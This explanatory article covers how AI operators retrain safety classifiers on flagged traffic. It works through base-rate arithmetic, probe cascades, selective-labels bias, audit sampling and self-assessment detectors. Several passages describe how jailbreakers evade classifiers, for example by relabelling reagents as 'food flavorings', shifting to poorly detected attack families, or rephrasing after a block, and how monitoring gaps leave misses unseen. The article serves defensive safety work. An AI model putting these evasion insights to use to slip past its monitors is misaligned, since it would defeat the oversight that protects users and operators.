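# Retraining AI Safety Classifiers on Flagged User Traffic

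## How flagged traffic becomes training data

A safety classifier is a model that reads users' messages to an AI system, the system's replies, or both, and scores how likely each exchange is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these classifiers on their traffic to catch the few users who want help with, for example, making a nerve agent or breaking into someone else's network. The companies also train the language model itself to refuse these requests, but they use classifiers as well because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse.

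Classifiers become less accurate as attackers switch methods and ordinary users take up new habits, and companies discover many of their classifiers' errors only after release. Operators therefore send some of the exchanges that the classifier flags to human reviewers, record each verdict (harmful or harmless) as a label, and train the next classifier on those labels. That classifier then selects the next batch for review, creating a feedback loop that skews the labels toward attacks it can already detect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells users of its consumer products in *Is my data used for model training?* that if its systems flag a conversation for safety review, it may use that conversation to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy.

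### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any exchange that scores above it. A flag may lead to a block, a second check or a human review. A lower threshold catches more harm but also affects more innocent users. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to set it. The operator runs the classifier on a set of harmless prompts, decides what share of them it can accept flagging, and sets the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a limit of 1%, ten are flagged.

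Suppose a company's model handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Of these, 800 belong to attack family A, a group of jailbreaks that share one technique, and the classifier flags 95% of them. The other 200 belong to family B, which uses a different technique, and the classifier flags only 10% of them. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges.

| | Exchanges per day | Flagged | Not flagged |
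|---|---|---|---|
| Attack family A | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Attack family B | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | 9,999 | 9,989,001 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,779 | 9,989,221 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, here 780 of 1,000, or 78%. Recall varies widely between families, and 180 of the 220 harmful exchanges it missed come from family B. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 780 of 10,779, or about 7%.

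So a classifier that clears 99.9% of harmless exchanges is still wrong in roughly thirteen of every fourteen flags. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common harm is in the traffic to begin with. Write *p* for that rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 0.0001, so correct flags make up 0.000078 of all traffic and false ones about 0.001, nearly thirteen times as much. A flag multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by *r*/*f*, which is 780, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 13. Better recall would hardly help, since precision would rise only to 9% even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful exchanges. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 harmless exchanges to about one in 12,800.

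How rare harm is depends on what the operator counts as harm. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of the prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. But about 3.4% of their random samples had at least one undesired label when they counted every category, including sexual content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators judged 2.7% of random posts on the social network Bluesky unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky's moderation had acted on. At a base rate of 2.7%, the classifier in the example would have a precision of about 96% without any changes. The 7% figure applies to narrow, dangerous categories, for which AI companies build their strictest classifiers.

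Since most flags are false alarms, small errors in setting the threshold matter a great deal. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on MTK, a detector that looks for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran it on harmless prompts from real users. Across four language models, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real-user prompts, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. The same overshoot at the company in the example would mean 23,000 to 54,000 false flags a day instead of 10,000. Setting the threshold on real-user prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2, one of the four models, average detection across twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57%.

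### Classifiers that block and monitors that read later

A real-time classifier has to decide while the language model is still writing its reply, which rules out most computationally heavy methods. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that checking every step with a second large language model adds cost and delay, often too much to be practical. They also note that a service that blocks too many conversations becomes unusable.

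An offline monitor reads stored traffic afterwards. It cannot stop an exchange as it happens, but it can be larger and slower than the real-time classifier and so can outperform it, as Anthropic observed in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). This makes it one source of attacks that the real-time classifier missed. It can also look for patterns across many exchanges. In one method, described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a model summarizes individual interactions, then analyzes the summaries for signs of account-level misuse, such as an influence operation whose individual messages all look innocent. Offline monitoring requires keeping the data for some time. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model for this reason, since the most sophisticated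 misuse can span several sessions and accounts.

A cascade gets some of the accuracy of a slow classifier at nearly the speed of a fast one. The best-documented example is the Anthropic system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026). Its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal activations that the language model already computes as it reads and writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the paper's estimate is about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe scores every exchange as the reply is generated, and it smooths the score over neighboring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

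When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second-stage classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the prompt and the reply together. An earlier version judged outputs alone, and attackers got past it by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless without the prompt. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%), and the system refuses only when the final score is high.

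Users never notice an escalation, so the first stage can raise many more false alarms than a classifier that refuses outright. For a month starting December 1, 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode, where it scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one escalated exchange in 110. The first generation of these classifiers had refused 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system needs about 1% more compute, down from 23.7%.

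The 0.05% refusal rate is a good result, but it gives neither precision nor recall, because it doesn't show how many of the refused exchanges were harmful or how many harmful ones got through. Anthropic's summary also describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas in the paper it is the rate across all queries. The evidence on misses comes from red-teamers (people hired to attack the system), who spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness. Two slower designs in the same paper had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the low rate was not due to the probe, which mainly reduced the computation needed.

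Google has taken a similar approach. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work that informed the probes now used to guard Gemini models against cyber misuse. They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears exchanges with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to a language model. When the language model reviewed about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

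### One turn of the cycle

In the earlier example of a company with 10 million exchanges a day, the classifier scores every exchange and flags 10,779. The system acts on these immediately, before anyone reviews them. *Building safeguards for Claude* lists the options Anthropic uses: it can add instructions that steer the model's reply, stop the reply in a narrow set of cases, and later warn or close an account that shows a pattern of violations.

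The flagged exchanges, or as many as the staff can read, then go into a review queue, which operators use to check the classifier as well as the users. Anthropic explained in an older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, that it queues human reviews to audit its automated systems and settle edge cases. A reviewer compares each exchange with the written policy and records a label. If reviewers at the example company read every flag and made no mistakes, they would produce 780 harmful labels and 9,999 harmless ones a day. The harmless labels are useful too, because each one identifies an exchange that the classifier flagged by mistake.

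Engineers add the new labels to the older training data and train a candidate classifier, which can take well under an hour. They compare the candidate with the current version on a frozen test set of carefully labeled examples kept out of training, checking for lost recall and new false alarms. If the candidate passes, they release it with its own threshold, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing from two different models. The new classifier then produces the flags for the next day's cycle.

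Flagged traffic from business customers, such as banks, may never become training data for the next classifier. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's scheme for these customers, flags can go straight to the customer's own staff, who confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Anthropic also promises never to train on enterprise data without explicit permission.

Few public accounts describe the whole cycle, and OpenAI's from 2022 is still the fullest. Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information, scored the sample with their latest model, chose a subset for labeling, retrained the model, and repeated the process. The subset included both high-scoring exchanges and some chosen purely at random.

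### Why operators train on their own traffic

Labeling live traffic is slow, expensive and intrusive, and public collections of harmful text already exist. To measure how useful those collections are, Markov and colleagues trained one model on about 90,000 public examples, a second on the same examples plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of that plus 60,000 labeled samples from their own traffic. They tested all three on production data and compared the areas under their precision-recall curves. This metric averages precision over the possible levels of recall and runs from 0 to 1.

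| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus own traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |

The model trained only on public data was close to useless at detecting self-harm. Extra examples alone don't seem to explain the third model's better result, because the second model had also gained tens of thousands and barely improved on that category. The exact figures deserve some caution, since the test set had only about 5,500 samples, which is few for something so rare, but noise is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

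Markov and colleagues blame differences in the text and in the definitions of harm. Their users' prompts were much longer than the public examples, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, and many of the prompts contained worked examples for the model to imitate. The public datasets also categorized harm differently from OpenAI's policy. Both problems have persisted since 2022. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trace the failures of deployed safety classifiers to the same mismatch between the policy behind the training data and the deploying company's policy, and to drift, the loss of accuracy as traffic changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on the long ones that real users often send.

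Anthropic's two-stage system is a partial counterexample. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on synthetic data, which a language model generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, and it held up well against red-teamers. Synthetic data may be the only practical starting point for classifiers that cover weapons of mass destruction, since an operator can't reasonably wait for enough real attempts to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues still name training data "more representative of production traffic" as one way to improve classifiers.

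## Why labels from flagged traffic hide missed attacks

Live traffic gives an operator realistic training examples, but when reviewers read only the exchanges that the current classifier flags, the attacks it misses go unlabeled. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for labels that exist only for cases an earlier decision picked out. In the running example, attack family B makes up 20% of the real attacks but only 2.6% of the labeled ones (20 of 780).

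The classifier is 9.5 times as likely to flag an attack from family A as one from family B (95% against 10%), so a true ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 38 to 1 in the labels. Waiting for more labels doesn't correct this ratio. After a month the operator has 22,800 examples of A and 600 of B, which is still 38 to 1. An engineer who set priorities by those counts would give family B a low priority, although it accounts for most of the missed attacks.

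The 20 labeled attacks from B may also be a poor sample of the family. They are the ones the classifier scored highest, perhaps because the attacker was clumsy or borrowed wording from family A, and the 180 it missed may look quite different. A classifier trained on the 20 might learn what the whole family has in common or only get better at spotting attacks like them, and there is no way to tell which from the flagged labels.

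### When attackers change methods

Suppose attackers notice that B works better and shift toward it until the 1,000 daily attacks are split evenly between A and B. The unchanged classifier now flags 475 attacks from A and 50 from B. Recall falls from 78% to 52.5%, and misses more than double. But the number of confirmed attacks on a dashboard drops from 780 to 525, which looks like a decline in attacks.

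The table compares this with a case of real improvement, in which attackers keep their old methods and a third of them give up.

| | Before | Attackers shift to B | Attacks really fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 673 |
| Missed attacks | 220 | 475 | 148 |
| True recall | 78% | 52.5% | 78% |
| Confirmed attacks | 780 | 525 | 525 |
| Total flags | 10,779 | 10,524 | 10,524 |
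| Precision | 7.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The operator sees only the bottom three rows, where the last two columns are identical.

Recording which family each attack belongs to gives reviewers one clue, because confirmed B attacks will rise from 20 to 50 a day, whereas a real decline in attacks would cut them to about 13. This only works if reviewers recognize B as a family and the classifier catches some of it. If half the attackers had instead moved to a method that the classifier never flags, the dashboard would show 475 attacks, all from A.

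### What flagged traffic can and can't measure

Precision depends only on the flagged exchanges, so the operator can measure it well, even from a random sample of the flags.

Calculating recall also requires the number of harmful exchanges among the 9,989,221 that the classifier didn't flag. Recall is 100% if there are none and 0.8% if there are 100,000, and the review data fit both equally well. The false positive rate also depends on unlabeled traffic, but because nearly all traffic is harmless, it changes only from 0.100% to 0.101% over the same range of misses. An operator can therefore know its classifier's false positive rate quite precisely while knowing almost nothing about how many attacks the classifier misses. To estimate that number, it needs labels from unflagged traffic, for instance from an audit sample.

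Labels from flagged traffic support some comparisons. The operator can work out the effect of a stricter threshold by counting how many of the 780 known attacks and 9,999 known false alarms score below it. It can't do this for a looser threshold, which would flag exchanges that nobody has labeled. This data also puts a candidate classifier at a disadvantage. All 780 known attacks are known because the current classifier flagged them, so the candidate can at best tie with it on attacks caught, even if it would also catch all 180 missed attacks from family B.

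### The same problem in medicine, courts and policing

*Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) addresses the medical version of this problem, now usually called verification bias. Patients who test positive get a definitive check such as a biopsy, but most who test negative don't. Suppose 100 patients test positive, and doctors biopsy all of them and find that 80 are ill. Another 900 test negative, and doctors biopsy 90 of them and find that 9 are ill. Among the biopsied patients, the test caught 80 of 89 cases, an apparent recall of 90%. But 10% of the biopsied negatives were ill, so probably about 90 of all 900 were, and the true recall is closer to 80 in 170, or 47%.

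That correction is valid if the choice of whom to biopsy depended only on the test result and other recorded facts. The same arithmetic applies to safety classifiers, but it requires labels for some unflagged traffic, which an operator that reviews only flagged traffic doesn't have. Attackers, unlike diseases, can also study the classifier and change their methods to avoid it.

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied decisions such as bail. If a judge jails a defendant, the court never finds out whether that defendant would have skipped trial. Judges also notice things that never enter the record, so a released defendant and a jailed one may differ even when their files look alike. The paper's remedy uses the cases of more lenient judges, which include outcomes for people whom stricter judges would have jailed.

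An AI operator can still get the missing labels for unflagged exchanges if it keeps the exchanges and pays reviewers to read them, whereas nobody can ever observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Courts, however, have lenient judges to compare with stricter ones, and a single classifier with a single threshold allows no such comparison unless the operator deliberately lowers the threshold for some of its traffic.

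Unlike those two cases, predictive policing involves a cycle in which today's labels determine where the system looks tomorrow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who visits one of two neighborhoods each day. The model uses an urn with balls of two colors, one for each neighborhood. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighborhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color is added to the urn.

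When both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the model doesn't settle on an equal split of patrols. The long-run split is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, a fair split would be about 48% to 52%, but the model ends up sending every patrol to the second neighborhood. This happens because the higher-crime neighborhood's share of new crime records always exceeds its share of patrols, even if only slightly, and those records determine where the next patrols go.

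Crimes reported by residents reduce this effect, because those reports arrive regardless of where officers patrol. Under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, the quieter neighborhood gets 46% of patrols, close to its fair share, if reports carry half the weight in the data. It gets 29% if they carry 5% of the weight, and only 9% if they carry 1%. For an AI company, the equivalent would be reports of attacks from sources other than the classifier, such as user complaints or tips from outside researchers. A modest number of these could help a lot, if the model carries over.

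The policing analogy carries over only in part. Sending a patrol to one neighborhood takes it away from the other, but a classifier scores every exchange, so flagging an attack from A doesn't stop it from flagging one from B. The two compete only when reviewers can't read everything, or when engineers tune the threshold to suit the attacks they know about. Training on A may also improve detection of B if the two share features, while arrests in one neighborhood reveal nothing about another. So there is no reason to expect recall on B to fall to zero automatically. But an exchange that scores below the threshold has no chance of review, whereas the urn model gives every neighborhood with a ball left in the urn some chance of a visit.

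### How an early mistake locks itself in

An operator can also create a blind spot inside the flagged traffic by how it chooses what to read. Suppose it sorts flagged exchanges into bands by score, and one band receives 100 exchanges a day, of which 30% are harmful, though the operator doesn't know this. It reads three exchanges from each band and keeps reviewing a band only if at least 10% of that band's labels so far are harmful.

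The chance that the first three labels are all harmless is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If that happens, the operator estimates that 0% of the exchanges in the band are harmful and stops reviewing them. About 30 harmful exchanges a day then go unread, and the operator gets no new labels from the band that could correct the estimate.

Errors in the other direction get corrected. If the first three labels were all harmful, the operator would overestimate the danger, keep reading, and soon find that the rate was nearer 30%. The errors that remain are therefore those that make traffic look safe. Reading ten exchanges first cuts the chance of wrongly dropping a band to 2.8%, but an operator with 20 such bands would still have a 44% chance of losing at least one this way.

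*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem in a related setting. A language model answers a stream of questions and attaches a confidence level to each answer. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a human expert, and only the expert's review shows whether the model was right. The system must use these labels to determine which confidence levels are reliable. Accepting an answer corresponds to leaving an exchange unread, and a confidence level corresponds to a score band.

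Their algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids the trap by being pessimistic. Instead of the average of the labels so far, it uses the worst accuracy that those labels still make plausible. Translated to the example, the operator would use the highest plausible harm rate. After *n* harmless labels and no harmful ones, the paper's bound works out to

highest plausible harm rate = 1 − e^(−*b*/*n*), where *b* = ln *T* + ln ln *T*

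and *T* is the number of decisions the system expects to make. For 100 days of traffic in the band, *T* is 10,000 and *b* is about 11.4.

After three harmless labels in a row, the plausible harm rate now still extends up to 98%, so review continues. This upper bound falls below 10% only after 109 harmless labels in a row, which will essentially never happen in a band that is 30% harmful. As labels accumulate, the estimate for that band settles near 30% and review continues.

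Pessimism takes up reviewer time. If 5% of a band's exchanges are actually harmful, too few to justify review under the policy, the operator would still have to read nearly 700 of them, or about a week of that band's traffic, before the bound allowed it to stop. The full algorithm limits this by also taking queue length into account, requiring stronger grounds for review as the backlog grows.

Saketos and colleagues measure performance by regret, the extra loss a system accumulates compared with one given the true accuracies from the start. When no confidence level is close to the cut-off, KL-PBD's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of that number. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

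They then ran simulations on answers from three small Qwen models to two sets of math problems and one set of medical exam questions, with 100 runs of 100,000 questions for each of the nine combinations. They compared KL-PBD with a "greedy" version that differed only in using the plain average of the labels. The greedy version's regret was between 2.5 and 25 times that of KL-PBD. In eight of the nine combinations, it did worse than a rule that never learned from labels and used the model's confidence score as is.

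The greedy version's results also depended heavily on chance. In one combination, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs of the same algorithm on the same data. The runs with the fewest expert queries did worst, as one would expect if an early string of correct answers had led the system to stop querying. A variant of KL-PBD with a less cautious bound did even better than the original in all nine combinations, so a system can apparently be much less pessimistic than the basic algorithm, as long as it doesn't rely on the plain average.

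The guarantees assume that experts are always right and that questions are drawn independently from a distribution that never changes. A safety team can't fully meet these assumptions. With a fixed distribution, the algorithm has no reason to recheck a level once it has good evidence that the level is reliable. An attacker who moved into a band that the operator had already cleared would benefit from the lack of further checks.

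A pessimistic rule has another limit even if those assumptions hold. In the running example, the unflagged traffic contains 220 harmful exchanges among nearly 10 million, or about one in 45,000. With enough labels, the rule would correctly estimate that this traffic is almost entirely harmless, and it would be reasonable to stop sampling there. The bound helps in bands where harm is common but early labels were misleading. Most of family B is in traffic where harm is rare, so finding it requires a method other than estimating the average rate of harm.

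### Traffic that no classifier scores

Each extra filter between the traffic and the reviewers can hide more real cases. Anthropic monitors AI agents run by its own staff for misbehavior, and a second stage removes likely false alarms before researchers read about 50 cases a week. According to the commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. Someone who read only the 50 remaining cases could not tell that true positives were missing.

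In the extreme case, the classifier doesn't run, so the traffic gets no score or flag. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed such a gap, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes it in detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concluded that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

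The cause was a software setting intended for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so traffic that should have raised a flag "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the company. Without flags to check, an operator can't estimate even precision, and a dashboard of confirmed attacks would have shown none on these platforms.

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could review them later. Constantin reports that Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every human turn from the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

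This is fairly reassuring, since the scan covered all the human turns, not a sample. But checking the 62 transcripts can't count what Sonnet 5 missed, a weakness of any review that starts from flags. The red-teaming sessions could partly address this. If Anthropic knows how many of them involved real attempts to get help with biological weapons, it could use the share that Sonnet 5 flagged to estimate the model's recall, at least for the kinds of attacks red-teamers use.

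Anthropic also argues that the gap did little harm because real progress toward a weapon takes weeks of repeated help, which would leave many transcripts to find. Zvi is skeptical, since someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. But he agrees with Anthropic that undiscovered gaps like this one are the larger worry. Anthropic raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

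An operator can search for such gaps without knowing anything about the attacks by comparing the number of exchanges its models handle on each platform with the number its classifiers scored. Even counting flags would help, because a working classifier always raises some false alarms. The contractor platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day. At the false positive rate in the running example, that traffic should produce around 400 false flags a day even if every user is innocent, so a long run of zeros means the classifier is not running.

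## How to find the attacks the classifier missed

### Random audits

The most direct way to count missed attacks is to have reviewers read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. The operator doesn't need to know what the attacks look like, so the audit can turn up methods nobody had thought of. But it takes a lot of reading when misses are rare. In the running example, the 220 misses are about one in 45,000 unflagged exchanges, so a sample of 10,000 has only a 20% chance of containing any.

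Most audits of that size will therefore find nothing, which proves little. If a share *p* of the traffic is harmful, the chance that *n* random exchanges are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 harmless labels in a row, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful. That still allows about 3,000 misses a day. The classifier catches 780 attacks a day, so its recall could be as low as 21%.

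Finding one miss doesn't help much either. The best estimate would be about 1,000 misses a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 to roughly 5,600. An operator that repeated the audit every day for a month would find about seven misses and could narrow the range to between 90 and 480 a day. But that takes 300,000 reviews and yields only about seven training examples. The estimate would also be an average over a month in which attackers may have changed methods.

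Random samples work far better where harm is common, because even a small sample then contains many examples. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample to estimate that Grok, the AI model on the social network X, made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including 23,000 of children.

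### Sampling by risk score

An operator can find more misses per review by reading the exchanges that look most suspicious, as long as it knows each exchange's chance of being picked. Suppose a second model also scores the unflagged traffic, and the top 0.1% by score (about 9,990 exchanges) contains 70% of the misses, or 154. If reviewers read 2,000 of these at random, they will find about 31 misses on average. If they read 2,000 exchanges picked at random from all unflagged traffic, they will find about 0.04.

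Taken at face value, though, the result is badly misleading. A harm rate of 31 in 2,000, applied to all the unflagged traffic, would imply more than 150,000 misses a day. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each harmful exchange in the sample as 1/*π* exchanges, where *π* is the probability that the operator would pick it:

estimated misses = sum of 1/*π* over the harmful exchanges in the sample.

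This works because each missed attack has probability *π* of entering the sample and, if sampled, counts as 1/*π*, so on average it contributes *π* × 1/*π* = 1. The estimate therefore equals the true total on average, however good or bad the second model's scores are. In the example, *π* is 2,000/9,990, or about 0.2, so each of the 31 sampled misses counts as about five and the estimate is about 155.

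This covers only the top 0.1%. The other 66 misses had no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for that, so the operator also has to sample the rest of the traffic. Suppose it reviews a random sample of another 8,000 exchanges from there. Each exchange then has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of selection, so each miss found counts as roughly 1,250. About 95% of the time the reviewers find none and the estimate stays near 155, but about 5% of the time they find one and it jumps to around 1,400. The estimates average 220, which is the correct total, but any single day's estimate is unlikely to be close to that.

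| Reviews | Misses found, on average | Misses still possible if the random part finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 0.2 | about 3,000 |
| 2,000 from the top 0.1% | 31 | no useful limit |
| 2,000 from the top 0.1% and 8,000 from the rest | 31 | about 3,700 outside the top 0.1% |

Risk-based sampling thus supplies new training examples very well but hardly improves the upper limit on attacks that both models overlook. An operator that also needs a better limit has to pay for that separately. The choice of second score matters too, because an operator that reused the first classifier's scores and read the exchanges just below the threshold would mostly find near-misses and would miss the attacks from family B that scored close to zero.

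### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used this approach every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which measures prevalence. The paper defines prevalence as the share of all views that went to content violating a given policy, so each violating item counts in proportion to its views.

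Each item's chance of selection is proportional to a weight,

*w* = *C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*),

where *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents control how strongly views and risk affect the choice. With both at zero, every item has the same chance. With both at one, an item that scores 0.8 is about 40 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular one that scores 0.02. The small constant *ε* keeps low-scoring items from dropping out altogether, and new items without a score get the day's median.

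To draw the sample from a stream of tens of millions of items, the system gives each item a random number *U* between 0 and 1, computes −ln(*U*)/*w*, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Heavier items tend to get smaller results, and the system never has to hold more than the sample itself in memory. It then estimates

prevalence = sum of (*C* × *y*/*p*) ÷ sum of (*C*/*p*),

where both sums run over the sampled items, *p* is an item's selection probability, and *y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In an AI company's version, each exchange would have one "view", so *C* would drop out.

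A large language model writes most of the labels. It receives the images or video frames, the title and the text of the policy, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model must reach a minimum quality on a gold set, which contains items that policy experts have labeled. After launch, people check a random subset of each day's sample, and the team retests the model on updated gold sets. On those sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'.

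Engineers also check the sampling when they update the risk model, by computing prevalence with both the old and the new scores. The two estimates should agree within the margin of error because the weighting cancels out the scores' effect on the estimate. A worse risk model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't push it up or down.

Dobi and colleagues report results for three policy areas, whose names they keep confidential along with the absolute rates.

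| Policy area | Violations found, compared with sampling by views alone | Labels per day | Smallest change the team can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times as many | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times as many | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times as many | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Labeling took about a fifteenth as long and cost less than a tenth as much as a process that used only human reviewers. Pinterest went from measuring prevalence monthly or quarterly to measuring it daily.

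An AI company looking for rare attacks shouldn't expect the same precision. By the paper's formulas, detecting a 6% change in area A requires at least about 600 violations in a day's sample of 50,000. In the running example, a random sample of 50,000 unflagged exchanges would contain one attack. Dobi and colleagues list very rare harms as a limitation and suggest larger samples or weekly totals.

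The labeling model's mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose a model labels a random million unflagged exchanges, catches 90% of the harmful ones, and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It marks about 20 real attacks and 1,000 innocent exchanges, so the measured rate is 46 times too high. The paper gives a standard correction,

true rate = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the labeling model's recall and *f* its false positive rate. But if *f* were really 0.098% and the operator assumed 0.1%, the correction would put the number of misses at about zero. Pinterest leaves the correction out of its main metric and tracks the two error rates separately.

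Having people read the 1,020 marked exchanges would be safer. They would find about 20 missed attacks, whereas reviewing 1,020 exchanges at random would most likely find none. The sample would also still be random, so it would systematically leave out only attacks that the labeling model can't recognize.

### Detectors with different blind spots

The example of risk-based sampling assumed a second score that ranks missed attacks highly. Anthropic has built a detector that could supply one, described in Zhang, Xia and colleagues' *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026). After Claude replies to a user, the system appends a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether it refused, and what led to the assessment. This adds little computation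 because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news article on the method, puts the increase at under 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier had rated high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a prompted language model, so the 78% measures agreement with another model and doesn't account for attacks that both miss. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and any blind spots in that model carry over to Claude.

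Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has nevertheless revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed since June 2026, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 gives two examples. In one, self-assessment flagged over 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. In the other, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance scams.

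These were both high-volume cases, probably because isolated misses are hard to find among so many false positives. In the running example, a false positive rate of 1% means about 100,000 false flags a day on traffic that the first classifier had passed. Even if self-assessment caught 78% of the 220 misses, which is optimistic because they are probably harder than average, reviewing 2,000 of its flags at random would find only three or four. Anthropic addresses this by grouping flags. According to 凤凰网, a nightly process sorts them by organization, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. This makes it easy to spot a customer with 100,000 violations, but not someone who asks one dangerous question and leaves.

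Self-assessment seems to generalize to kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and 凤凰网 reports that recall on the missing category barely fell, staying above 80% for fraud. Model size mattered much more. In a test of four sizes, recall at a 1% false positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

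O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model judging the conversation is the same one an attacker may have just talked into helping. A separate classifier is less capable but took no part in that exchange. Anthropic's results partly support this objection. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic tried self-assessment as a real-time block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what triggered the block and rephrase. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers get no immediate feedback.

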